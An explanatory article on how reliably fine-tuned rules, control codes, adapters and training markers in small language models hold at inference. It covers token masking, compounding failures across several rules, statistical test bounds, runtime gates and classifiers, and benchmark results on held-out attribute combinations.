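# Do fine-tuning constraints hold at inference? Training, routing and gating in small language models

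## What fine-tuning can promise and what a running system can enforce

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One use is to make the model follow rules, such as answering in one language, staying brief, or avoiding certain subjects. The finished model then runs under conditions that the training examples may not have covered. For example, someone might add new instructions around a user's message, turn on several rules at once, connect the model to a database, or put a second program between the model and its users. Researchers have been testing how reliably models follow their trained rules under those conditions, and when a separate program has to enforce the rules while the model runs.

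Much of this work concerns small language models, which companies can run and modify on their own machines. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) met that definition. Three billion parameters is a popular size. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists models of about that size from Meta, Mistral AI and Apple among those that developers build into agents, software in which a model plans steps and calls tools. In 2026, Apple introduced AFM 3 Core, a 3-billion-parameter model for its devices.

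Suppose an internet provider fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model to answer its customers. Each reply should be in the customer's language, stay under a set length, and never give legal advice.

### Next-token prediction, adapters and control tags

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

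$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The first long round of training does this over a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on, say, 20,000 of the provider's own support conversations.

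Changing all 3 billion weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers train an adapter instead, which is a small set of added weights, and leave the original ones fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$ with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, a rank-32 adapter stores two thin matrices, $B$ with 32 columns and $A$ with 32 rows, and the model computes with $W + BA$. The original matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a toolkit that lets outside developers train rank-32 adapters for Apple's 3-billion-parameter model. Each adapter fits only one version of the model, so every new version needs a new adapter.

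A control tag is a marker attached to training examples so that it can later call up a behaviour. (Researchers also write control code, control token or training marker.) The idea goes back at least to Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, who trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text with a code at the front of each sequence. The codes recorded where the text came from: Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, a particular forum. The model thus learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code, by minimising

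$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

where $k$ runs over the training texts, $i$ over the positions in each text, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Given the opening words "A knife" and a horror code, CTRL produced a story with a weeping spider. With the same words and a reviews code, it produced a satisfied customer's product review.

CTRL was trained on its control codes during pretraining. The internet provider adds its tags during fine-tuning, but the loss has the same form. Each example begins with tags that describe the reply, such as German, short, and no legal advice. No software connects the "no legal advice" tag to the rule. The tag is just extra tokens at the start of the text, and it affects the reply only through correlations that training stored in the weights.

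In runtime composition, the provider combines tags, prompts, adapters, tools and even other models as the conversation requires. Some of these combinations may never have occurred in training. If the German tag and the legal-advice tag each appeared in thousands of training examples but never in the same one, the two together form a held-out combination. More generally, a distribution shift is any difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it receives in use. For example, a new tariff could cause a distribution shift by setting off a wave of angry letters about contract law.

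### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The claim "The model does not give legal advice" could be a universal guarantee that the model never breaks the rule on any input. It could also be a bounded failure rate, for example that the model breaks the rule in at most one in a thousand conversations drawn from a stated distribution, at a stated confidence level. Very often it is an average score, such as 98% on a test set.

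An average score doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model that scores 98% might fail at random in one conversation out of fifty, or it might give legal advice every time a customer mentions a court, if 2% of customers do. The second model is much worse to deploy, since anyone who finds the trigger can make it fail at will.

Fine-tuning optimizes average performance because its loss is a sum over sampled examples. Suppose legal questions make up 1% of the provider's data, and a change to the weights raises the loss by 1.9 on each legal question but lowers it by 0.02 on every other example. The total loss still falls slightly, even though the probability of the correct reply to a legal question drops to about a seventh of what it was.

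Training also pushes a wrong token's score down less as the token becomes rarer, because the push is proportional to the token's current probability. The push is strong at a probability of 10% and almost zero at one in a million, and the probability never reaches zero.

After training its model on example answers, Apple applied reinforcement learning, which replaces the loss with a reward for each complete answer. This method also optimizes an average, in this case the average reward. For ordinary text, a second model trained on human preferences assigns the reward, and Apple's graders disagreed with one another on about 20–30% of the preference data.

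Fine-tuning can still work well. A model can follow a trained rule on inputs very different from its training examples, and its failure rate can be very low. But someone has to measure that rate on the finished model, because low training loss does not show what it is.

### Scores, probabilities and masks

The usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the softmax, rules out a zero. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

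$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how sharply the distribution favours the top scores. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability. Keskar and colleagues illustrated this with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the most probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and Perth keep a share, and a decoder that samples will now and then pick one of them.

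If the token that would begin a piece of legal advice scores 10 below the best token at some point in the support model's reply, its probability at $T = 1$ is about one in 22,000. Over 100,000 conversations that reach this point, the provider should expect four or five violations. More fine-tuning might widen the gap to 20, which would lower the probability to one in 485 million. Halving the temperature instead would have the same effect. Many decoders also discard all but the top few dozen tokens before sampling, which reduces the probability of the discarded tokens to exactly zero. But they use the model's own ranking, so if the model wrongly ranks the forbidden token third on some input, that token can still be sampled.

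A mask, by contrast, makes disallowed tokens impossible to sample. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a checking program that receives the text so far and the whole vocabulary before the model generates each token. The program tests whether the text would still satisfy the rule with each candidate token added, and returns a list of ones and zeros. The decoder then sets the probability of every token marked zero to exactly zero before it samples. Setting the token's score to minus infinity has the same effect, since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the mask as an infinite penalty on disallowed tokens, where a finite penalty would only make them less likely.

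Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Decode-Time Grammars*. Prompting, fine-tuning and retrying all shift probabilities, but only a mask prevents the decoder from emitting a token, and it takes the same amount of computation however probable the token is. In one of their tests, a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote 60 database queries. When the prompt listed the legal column names, the queries still contained four references to columns that did not exist. With a mask, they contained none.

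Greedy decoding, the limit $T \to 0$ in which the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, gives a weaker guarantee. It makes the answer to a single prompt repeatable, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If the provider asks "Can I stop paying while my line is down?" and gets an acceptable answer, it will get that answer tomorrow. But this test doesn't show how the model will answer the same question with a typing error, or with a lawyer's letter pasted underneath, because a different prompt produces different scores and possibly a different top token. There are around $10^{111}$ thirty-word sequences from a list of 5,000 words, too many to test, and although most are gibberish, a customer could type any of them.

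The repeatability also ends when the model changes. In its February and June 2026 notes for developers, *Foundation Models updates*, Apple warns that operating system updates change its on-device model and tells developers to retest their prompts.

### Several rules at once

Each rule may look safe on its own. If rule $i$ holds with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, all $n$ rules hold together with probability

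$$P(\text{all kept}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If a model follows each of ten rules in 98% of replies, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten in $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, of replies. With twenty rules, that falls to about 67%. To keep all ten rules in 98% of replies, the provider would need the model to follow each one about 99.8% of the time.

Even without the strong assumption that rules fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure rates. If ten rules each fail in 2% of replies, all ten therefore hold in at least 80% of replies, however the failures overlap. They hold in at most 98%, which happens when all ten always fail on the same replies. For twenty such rules, the range is 60% to 98%.

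Those limits hold only if the 98% applies to each rule while the others are also active, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave language models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions that a program could check, and programming tasks with up to six. They tested ten models, mostly from 2024, including three small ones (the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). They then tried to predict how often a model would follow every instruction in the prompt.

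Multiplying success rates measured one instruction at a time predicted how often a model would follow all ten writing instructions with a mean error of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using rates measured with the other nine instructions present reduced the error to 0.02. Most of the error in these tests therefore came from measuring each instruction alone, rather than from multiplying the rates. In the programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

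A developer who measures each tag separately and multiplies the results to account for compounding will therefore probably still be too optimistic. Testing every combination is infeasible, but Harada and colleagues found a partial substitute. A simple regression on the number of instructions, fitted on prompts with up to nine, predicted the result at ten with an error of about 0.03. When it was fitted on prompts with up to five, its error was 0.15.

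*SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for coding models, shows the same decline in stronger systems. Even the best models score below 90 on a single instruction, and most fall below 50 when they must satisfy all of three or more instructions. Under the product formula, a score of 50 on three instructions corresponds to about 79% on each.

### What a clean test establishes

A bounded failure rate has to come from testing, and the arithmetic is short. If the model breaks a rule with probability $p$ on each input, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.1%. (If the rate were exactly 0.1%, a clean run of that length would still happen about one time in twenty.)

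For a company with 100,000 conversations a day, that result is compatible with up to 100 violations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the provider took its 3,000 test messages from last spring's archive, the bound applies only to customers like last spring's, writing under the tags and prompts it tested. Ten tags that can each be on or off make 1,024 settings, and a separate bound of 0.1% for each setting would take about 3 million tests.

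The same arithmetic shows why a proof about a mask is useful. A test of sixty database queries that found no invalid columns would only bound the failure rate at around 5%. Zhang and colleagues can claim more because they prove that, under their mask, every finished output refers only to names that exist. Their proof assumes that the masking software implements the grammar exactly and that the record of existing names is accurate. An engineer can inspect these assumptions one at a time, which nobody can yet do for 3 billion weights.

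### Routers, gates and monitors

The provider can place components around the support model that act while the model runs. A router selects which model, adapter, tag or tool handles an input. It might load the billing adapter for a question about an invoice, or pass a difficult case to a larger model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* lists how often such hand-overs happen as one of the basic measurements of an agent, along with cost and task success.

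A gate allows, blocks or switches a behaviour based on a test at runtime. The provider's gate might hold back a reply that contains legal advice and send a fixed sentence instead. A monitor observes inputs, outputs or internal activity and reports problems, and it may or may not be able to block them. A program that scores replies for legal content is only a monitor if it just logs the scores, but it is also a gate if a high score stops the message.

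The test inside a gate can be ordinary code or another trained model. A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. A probe is a small, simpler classifier trained to detect some property from the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its scores. A hard constraint, by contrast, is a rule that program code enforces by making a violating output impossible. The token mask is the standard example.

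Real products combine these methods with training. When an app asks Apple's on-device model for data in a fixed structure, the framework inserts a description of the structure into the prompt. The model was trained on such descriptions in its later training, and the operating system also applies constrained decoding. For safety, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports alignment training in the base model, more safety data in the adapters for individual features, and guardrail models that intercept harmful prompts. A simple list of overrides covers risks found later. For example, a slur in a prompt can trigger a warning in the writing tools.

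### The limit of runtime enforcement

Code can guarantee only what it can check. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for enforcing rules about the meaning of generated programs, states formally when such a guarantee holds. Constrained decoding depends on a function that checks whether the text so far can still grow into a valid output. (The paper calls this function a monitor, a narrower use of the word.) If the function is sound, meaning it never accepts text that breaks the rule, every output satisfies the rule.

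The provider's three rules differ in how easily they can be enforced under this condition. The length limit is easy to enforce because a program can count tokens and stop the reply at eighty, though it may cut a sentence in half. The language rule is harder. A mask can exclude Cyrillic letters, but German and Dutch share nearly all of their letters, and telling them apart reliably takes a trained classifier. A simple mask can't enforce the rule on legal advice. Blocking the word "lawsuit" still lets through "you could take them to court", and it also stops a harmless reply to a customer who needs an old invoice for a lawsuit. That second mistake is over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the active rules allow.

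Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own method. A mask built from a list of known names can ensure that a name exists and has the right type, but in general it cannot ensure that the output means the right thing, that a generated program will ever finish, or that a condition still holds as the underlying data change. Checking these properties requires an additional checker, if one exists.

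The provider could still get a universal guarantee on legal advice by permitting only sentences from an approved list. This would reduce flexibility, and masking one token at a time can also distort the choice among the permitted sentences. Suppose the unmasked model opens 90% of its replies with "Your" and 10% with "Please", and the list includes only 1% of its "Your" replies but all of its "Please" replies. "Please" then accounts for about 92% of the model's approved replies. But the masked decoder still picks "Your" 90% of the time, because some approved sentence begins with it, and then forces a continuation that is very unlikely under the model. *AdapTrack* (2025) addresses this distortion, with the stated goal of keeping valid outputs in the same proportions that the unmasked model would give them. The distortion is also a good reason to train the model to produce a format as well as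 enforce it, as Apple does, because the mask seldom has to force anything when the model already puts most of its probability on valid text.

For a forbidden topic in free text, the realistic gate is a safety classifier, which is itself a statistical model fitted to examples by lowering an average loss. If the support model gives legal advice in 2% of replies and the classifier misses a tenth of those, legal advice still gets through in 0.2% of all replies. This calculation is correct only if the miss rate was measured on violations that this model produces, and a new adapter or a new kind of customer can change that rate. Safety classifiers can also block acceptable text. Apple told developers in 2026 that it had adjusted its guardrails to reduce false positives.

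## Control codes tested on combinations absent from training

The internet provider's software may set the German and legal-advice tags together for the first time when a German customer asks about suing over a broken line. The most direct studies of such held-out combinations use control codes. Researchers leave chosen combinations out of the training data, then test the model on them.

### What the training objective leaves open

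In CTRL, Keskar and colleagues could also stack several codes in front of a text, for example a code for reviews followed by a star rating. For pairs of codes, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(a,b)\in S}\;\sum_{x\in D_{ab}} \log p_\theta(x \mid a,b)$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs that occur in the data and $D_{ab}$ holds the texts that carry both $a$ and $b$. A pair outside $S$ adds no term to the loss. One model might follow both codes of such a pair and another only the first, and their training losses could still be identical. The outcome depends on how training on the other pairs shaped the weights, which all pairs share.

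In an early test, Keskar and colleagues combined CTRL's code for a diet forum with its codes for English–German translation, and the model produced a coherent translation several lines long. They also combined the code for a politics forum with a French prompt, a pairing they could not find in the training data. But they showed only single examples of this "zero-shot code-mixing" and did not measure how often it worked.

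### A benchmark with missing combinations

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested control on attribute combinations absent from training in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four sets of labelled reviews. Fyelp has restaurant reviews labelled by sentiment, gender, tense and one of five cuisines (40 combinations). Amazon combines sentiment with six product topics (12), Mixture combines sentiment with four topics (8), and YELP combines sentiment with tense and singular or plural person (8).

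A grid with only sentiment and tense shows why it matters which combinations are missing:

| Combination | One held out | Half held out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, past | train | train |
| Positive, present | train | test |
| Negative, past | train | test |
| Negative, present | test | train |

With one combination held out, the training data still include positive reviews in both tenses, so a model can learn what the tense code changes when sentiment stays the same. With half the combinations held out, every positive training review is in the past tense and every negative one is in the present, so the two codes carry the same information. A model could fit the data perfectly by using the sentiment code to determine both sentiment and tense.

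CompMCTG has three kinds of split. Hold-Out removes a single combination, and Zhong and colleagues repeated it for every combination and averaged the results. Few-Shot keeps the smallest number of combinations that still includes every attribute, which is five of the 40 in Fyelp and two of the eight in YELP. ACD, short for Attribute Compound Divergence, trains on half the combinations and tests on the other half. It chooses the halves so that pairs of attributes, such as "positive" with "past", occur at very different rates in each. If pair $i$ has frequency $p_i$ in the training half and $q_i$ in the test half, the search looks for splits with a high value of

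$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\, q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. $D$ is 0 when the two halves have the same frequencies and 1 when they have no pair in common.

This choice makes a large difference. On Fyelp, when Zhong and colleagues divided the combinations at random, CTRL scored almost as well on the missing half as on the training half. With the ACD halves, its accuracy fell by 5.65%. A developer who tests a random selection of missing combinations could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for the harder ones. (Amazon and Mixture have only two attributes each, so a pair is already a full combination and the search has nothing to optimise. For these two datasets, the ACD and Few-Shot results are the same.)

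All the trained methods in the benchmark start from GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. "CTRL" here means fine-tuning that model on texts with control codes in front, not the original CTRL model. For each combination, every trained method continued 35 opening phrases ten times each. Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the text had the requested attributes, using a separate classifier for each attribute, built on the language model RoBERTa-Large.

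The reported accuracy is an average over attributes, so a text with the right sentiment and the wrong tense counts as half correct. Random guessing would score about 41% across the four datasets. The classifiers also make mistakes, and the gender classifier is right on only 71% of real Fyelp reviews. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-tested 12 control systems, including the original CTRL, with shared prompts and several classifiers per attribute. Most scored worse than their developers had reported. CompMCTG's comparisons between methods are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute numbers, since all methods are scored with the same classifiers.

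### How much accuracy the methods lose

The table below gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets, first on combinations seen in training and then on held-out ones. Contrastive Prefix resembles CTRL, but it learns a short block of vectors for each attribute instead of using ordinary tokens as codes. Dis-Lens learns a region of an internal space for each attribute separately, then searches at runtime for a point where the regions for the requested attributes overlap. FUDGE and PPLM use a classifier to steer a language model as it generates text.

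| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Dis-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |

CTRL loses 4.8% of its accuracy under Hold-Out, 10.1% under ACD and 15.3% under Few-Shot, while Dis-Lens loses 34.5%, 42.1% and 41.4%. (Zhong and colleagues report an average loss of 22.3% for Dis-Lens over Hold-Out and ACD, but their accuracies give 38.3%.) On Few-Shot, CTRL keeps about two thirds of its advantage over random guessing, and Dis-Lens keeps less than a quarter. Human raters scored how well each text matched the whole requested combination on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores showed the same pattern. On ACD, CTRL's score fell from 3.80 to 3.55 and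 Dis-Lens's from 4.44 to 2.42.

CTRL's average accuracy drops only mildly on held-out combinations, but the drop varies widely between attributes. On the Few-Shot split of YELP, accuracy on held-out combinations was 82% for sentiment, 63% for tense and 48% for person. Guessing would give 50% on each, so the code for person no longer worked, although its accuracy on seen combinations was 77%. On Fyelp, accuracy barely fell for sentiment and cuisine but fell to about chance for gender and tense. If the provider's tags behaved like this, the model might keep answering in German while the legal-advice tag had no effect, and the average over the tags would still look tolerable.

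For Dis-Lens, Zhong and colleagues found a likely cause. They plotted its internal space after training on negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets and positive reviews of cars. The regions for sentiment and subject overlapped in four places, which matched the four training combinations. There was essentially no overlap for positive reviews of films, so the runtime search had no suitable region to find. The attributes couldn't be combined freely because the overlaps came from the particular combinations in the training data.

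The benchmark also includes Llama 2 7B with no fine-tuning, prompted with five example texts. Its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 40.8% under Hold-Out. The drop is weak evidence about combining attributes, because the prompts changed too. For seen combinations, all five examples had the requested attributes, but for held-out combinations, the examples came from random combinations. The prompts also used opaque labels such as "cuisine-1", which the model could learn the meaning of only from the examples.

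### Steering at runtime did no better

One might hope to avoid the problem by leaving the language model alone and controlling it from outside. FUDGE works this way. For each candidate next token $x_i$, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have attribute $a$, and the decoder multiplies this by the language model's own probability:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

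On held-out combinations, FUDGE scored about the same as guessing. But the way Zhong and colleagues set it up probably contributed to this. Their classifier had one output for each full combination, and no training text belonged to a held-out one, so the classifier had no way to learn what such a text looks like. The original FUDGE, as Zhang, Glass and He (2022) describe it in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, trains a classifier for each attribute and multiplies their outputs:

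$$P(a_1,\dots,a_m \mid x_{\le i}) = \prod_k P(a_k \mid x_{\le i})$$

Each of these classifiers would have been trained on its own attribute. The result is therefore evidence against a runtime controller trained on whole combinations, but it doesn't show how well one built from separate parts would work.

PPLM uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the language model's internal activations during generation. Its score drops the least in the benchmark from seen to unseen combinations, by 3.7% on average, but only because it was already low, at about 41% on the seen ones. Raters gave its texts about 1.1 out of 5 for fluency.

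### Commands in ordinary language

Zhang, Glass and He got a much better result from plain fine-tuning. They replaced codes with commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic", which a program generated from a grammar with many alternative phrasings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to continue each command with a matching text. The commands controlled length and either the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review.

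To create held-out combinations, they chose one topic at a time and removed the length from every command for that topic. The model might then see commands for sports articles and commands for short business articles, but never a command for a short sports article. They counted a text as correct only if both attributes were right. Accuracy on the news data was 59.3%, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all combinations. On the reviews, the corresponding figures were 53.7% and 54.7%.

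They also built a version of FUDGE with one classifier that judged whether a text matched the whole command. When training included all combinations, this runtime controller reached 91.4% accuracy on news, far better than the fine-tuned model. On held-out combinations, its accuracy fell to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews.

Zhang, Glass and He did not run the held-out test on a version with ordinary codes, so the fine-tuned model's success does not establish that natural language helped. The test was also fairly easy. It removed three of 12 combinations on the news data and five of 25 on the reviews, and articles of every length on the chosen topic stayed in the training set. CTRL also lost little in CompMCTG when most combinations remained, so both studies suggest that fine-tuning copes well when only a few combinations are missing.

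Attributes missing from training were much harder to control than missing combinations. When Zhang, Glass and He removed one news topic from training altogether and then asked for it by name, the fine-tuned model produced it 22% of the time, compared with 97% for topics it had seen. Adding three more news datasets with other topics raised the rate for the missing topic to 45%.

### Rehearsing recombination

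If training on some combinations doesn't prepare a model for others, developers can try to make that preparation part of the training objective. Zhong and colleagues do this with Meta-MCTG. Each training step starts with a batch of examples $B_1$, perhaps positive reviews in the past tense and negative ones in the present. The program takes a trial step on this batch:

$$\theta_1 = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; B_1)$$

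It then draws a second batch $B_2$ from the training data, with the same attributes in different combinations, such as positive reviews in the present tense. It measures the loss of the trial weights $\theta_1$ on this batch, and makes the real update to the original weights by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta; B_1) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_1; B_2)$$

The second term penalises changes that help on the first batch but hurt on its recombinations. Zhong and colleagues usually set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

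They added this procedure to CTRL, Contrastive Prefix and a third method that trains on all attributes together. Accuracy on held-out combinations improved in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the median gain was about 0.6 percentage points. The largest gain, 3.64 points, was for CTRL on the ACD split of YELP, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.3%. The gap between seen and held-out combinations there shrank from 10.9 points to 7.8. Meta-MCTG can't be used on the Few-Shot split, because the training data there contain too few combinations to build the second batch. *MOSAIC* (2026) applies a related idea to learned safety tokens, which it trains in many combinations.

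Collecting examples of more combinations may help more than improving the training objective. In Fyelp, the Few-Shot training set has 8,750 reviews and the Hold-Out set has 68,250, but CTRL scored about 69% on seen combinations with either set. On held-out combinations, it scored 60% with Few-Shot and 68% with Hold-Out. The smaller set evidently had enough reviews for CTRL to learn the codes, but too few combinations for it to separate them. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separately varied the number of combinations and the number of images per combination in image generators. Adding combinations improved results on held-out ones more than adding images of each combination. If the same is true of text, a provider collecting 5,000 more conversations should choose ones that cover missing tag combinations.

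### Newer small models

GPT-2 Medium is very old, and newer models may behave differently. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) also used the Fyelp data, testing Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and two sizes of GPT-2 with a different control method from CTRL. During training, an encoder turns each review into a short vector that represents its attributes, and the language model learns to write the review from that vector. At runtime there is no review to encode, so software has to construct a vector from the requested attributes.

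Bing and Shao tried several ways of choosing a vector for a requested combination of attributes, all with the same trained weights. One method searched for a vector that the system's own classifiers would label with those attributes. It found such vectors, but even for combinations seen in training, the resulting texts scored close to the 42.5% expected from guessing, with 41.5% for Llama and 45.3% for Qwen. These vectors lay three to seven times as far from the training vectors as those that worked. The problem had not shown up in the training metrics. A small network that predicted the average vector for each combination did far better, scoring 76.1% with Llama and 64.2% with Qwen on a combination absent from training.

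The model had therefore learned to combine the attributes reasonably well, but a poor choice at runtime hid this completely. The 76.1% comes from a single missing combination, while CTRL's 68.3% for held-out combinations in Fyelp is an average over all 40, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, tested a harder case on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained one adapter on texts tagged with sentiment and another on texts tagged with topic, so training included no pairings of the two. They then switched both adapters on at runtime, combining them by adding their outputs, averaging their outputs or averaging their weights. They also combined five adapters trained on separate datasets. A text counted as correct only if it had both the right sentiment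 and the right topic.

On a set of short opening phrases, Llama 3.1 with averaged outputs did best, getting both sentiment and topic right in 40.8% of texts. On the same phrases, the sentiment adapter alone was right 89.5% of the time and the topic adapter alone 66.5%. If the two had worked independently when combined, both attributes would have been right in about 60% of texts.

Combining adapters for different attributes gave little or no improvement over the sentiment adapter alone. When the prompt asked for both attributes but only the sentiment adapter was on, Llama 3.1 got both right 37.5% of the time. Averaged over three sets of prompts, its best combination scored 26.8% and the sentiment adapter alone 26.4%. With Llama 3, the sentiment adapter alone beat every combination. Adding together adapters for the same attribute worked much better, and three sentiment adapters often controlled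 sentiment better than one. A provider that wants to load a "German" adapter and a "no legal advice" adapter together should compare the pair with each adapter alone, because the second may add almost nothing.

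## Training markers in a 7-billion-parameter model: inferred tags and set tags

In the tests on held-out combinations, the researchers always supplied the control codes. The internet provider's software may not be able to do this. When a customer writes "please keep it to two sentences", the model has to guess the tag or work without one unless some program adds it. *Treasure Hunt* (D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, reports some of the strongest results for tags learned in training. It compares a model that guessed its own tags with the same model when the tags were supplied.

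### Models that come to depend on their tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) faced the missing-tag problem early, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. For one model, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" token before acceptable sentences and a "bad" token before the rest, a method they call conditional training. The model still learned from the offensive text, but they always started generation with the "good" token. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without the tokens. They also masked both tokens during generation so that the model could not write "bad" before its next sentence and continue from there.

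If every training sentence starts with a token, text without one becomes an unusual input. Korbak and colleagues therefore left a random 1% of sentences untagged. This slightly improved the model's general ability, which they measured by its similarity to GPT-3, and had a negligible effect on toxicity.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, measured the problem at a larger scale. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on web pages, each preceded by its site address, and tested them without addresses. A standard model averaged 55.7% on ten tasks, while a model trained only on text with addresses averaged 50.3%. When 10% of the training text had no address, the average rose to 56.4%, or 56.7% if that text came last. Untagged training text thus removes the penalty for a missing tag, but it doesn't replace the information in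 the tag. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, tags in training lowered the next-token loss only if the test input also had tags.

### Training the model to write its own tags

D'souza and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to fill in missing tags itself. They used 2.7 million examples in 23 languages, with 90 markers in 13 categories. The markers describe the answer's length, language, subject, task, format, style, quality and source. Command R+, another Cohere model, assigned the subject, task or format where the datasets did not record it.

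Each example contains the marker list twice, once after the prompt and once at the start of the answer. With $x_d$ for the prompt, $y_d$ for the answer and $m_d$ for the full marker list, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d=1}^{|D|} \log p_\theta\big(y_d, m_d \mid \tilde m_d, x_d\big), \qquad \tilde m_d = \text{dropout}(m_d)$$

where dropout removes some or all of the markers from the prompt. Each term in the sum splits into two parts:

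$$\log p_\theta(m_d \mid \tilde m_d, x_d) \;+\; \log p_\theta(y_d \mid m_d, \tilde m_d, x_d)$$

The first part trains the model to write the right markers, and the second trains it to write an answer that fits them. If the prompt always contained the full list of markers, the model could do the first part by copying them.

The researchers used two kinds of dropout to prevent this. Dataset-level dropout removes the whole list from the prompt in a random share of examples. Sample-level dropout removes a random part of the list from each example. They never removed markers from the answer, so the model learned to write a full list before answering. By default both rates were 50%, so a given marker appeared in about a quarter of the prompts.

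To see what dropout contributed, they trained three versions with different dataset-level rates and kept the sample-level rate at 50%. They then gave each version prompts without markers and counted how often it wrote the right ones:

| Training prompts with no marker list | Subject | Task | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 53.6% | 47.4% | 99.2% |
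| 70% | 75.1% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 99.1% |

The first version was trained extensively to fill gaps in partial lists, including missing language markers, but it was never trained on prompts with no list. On those prompts, it got even the language wrong almost every time. A developer who tested it only on partial lists would have missed this. The other two versions nearly always identified the language but chose the wrong task about half the time.

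### What the markers improved

D'souza and colleagues compared the marker model with a baseline fine-tuned on the same examples without markers. Both models answered a set of difficult user questions, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Google's Gemma2-9B. The baseline won 32.1% of these comparisons, while the marker model won 37.8% when it inferred all its own markers.

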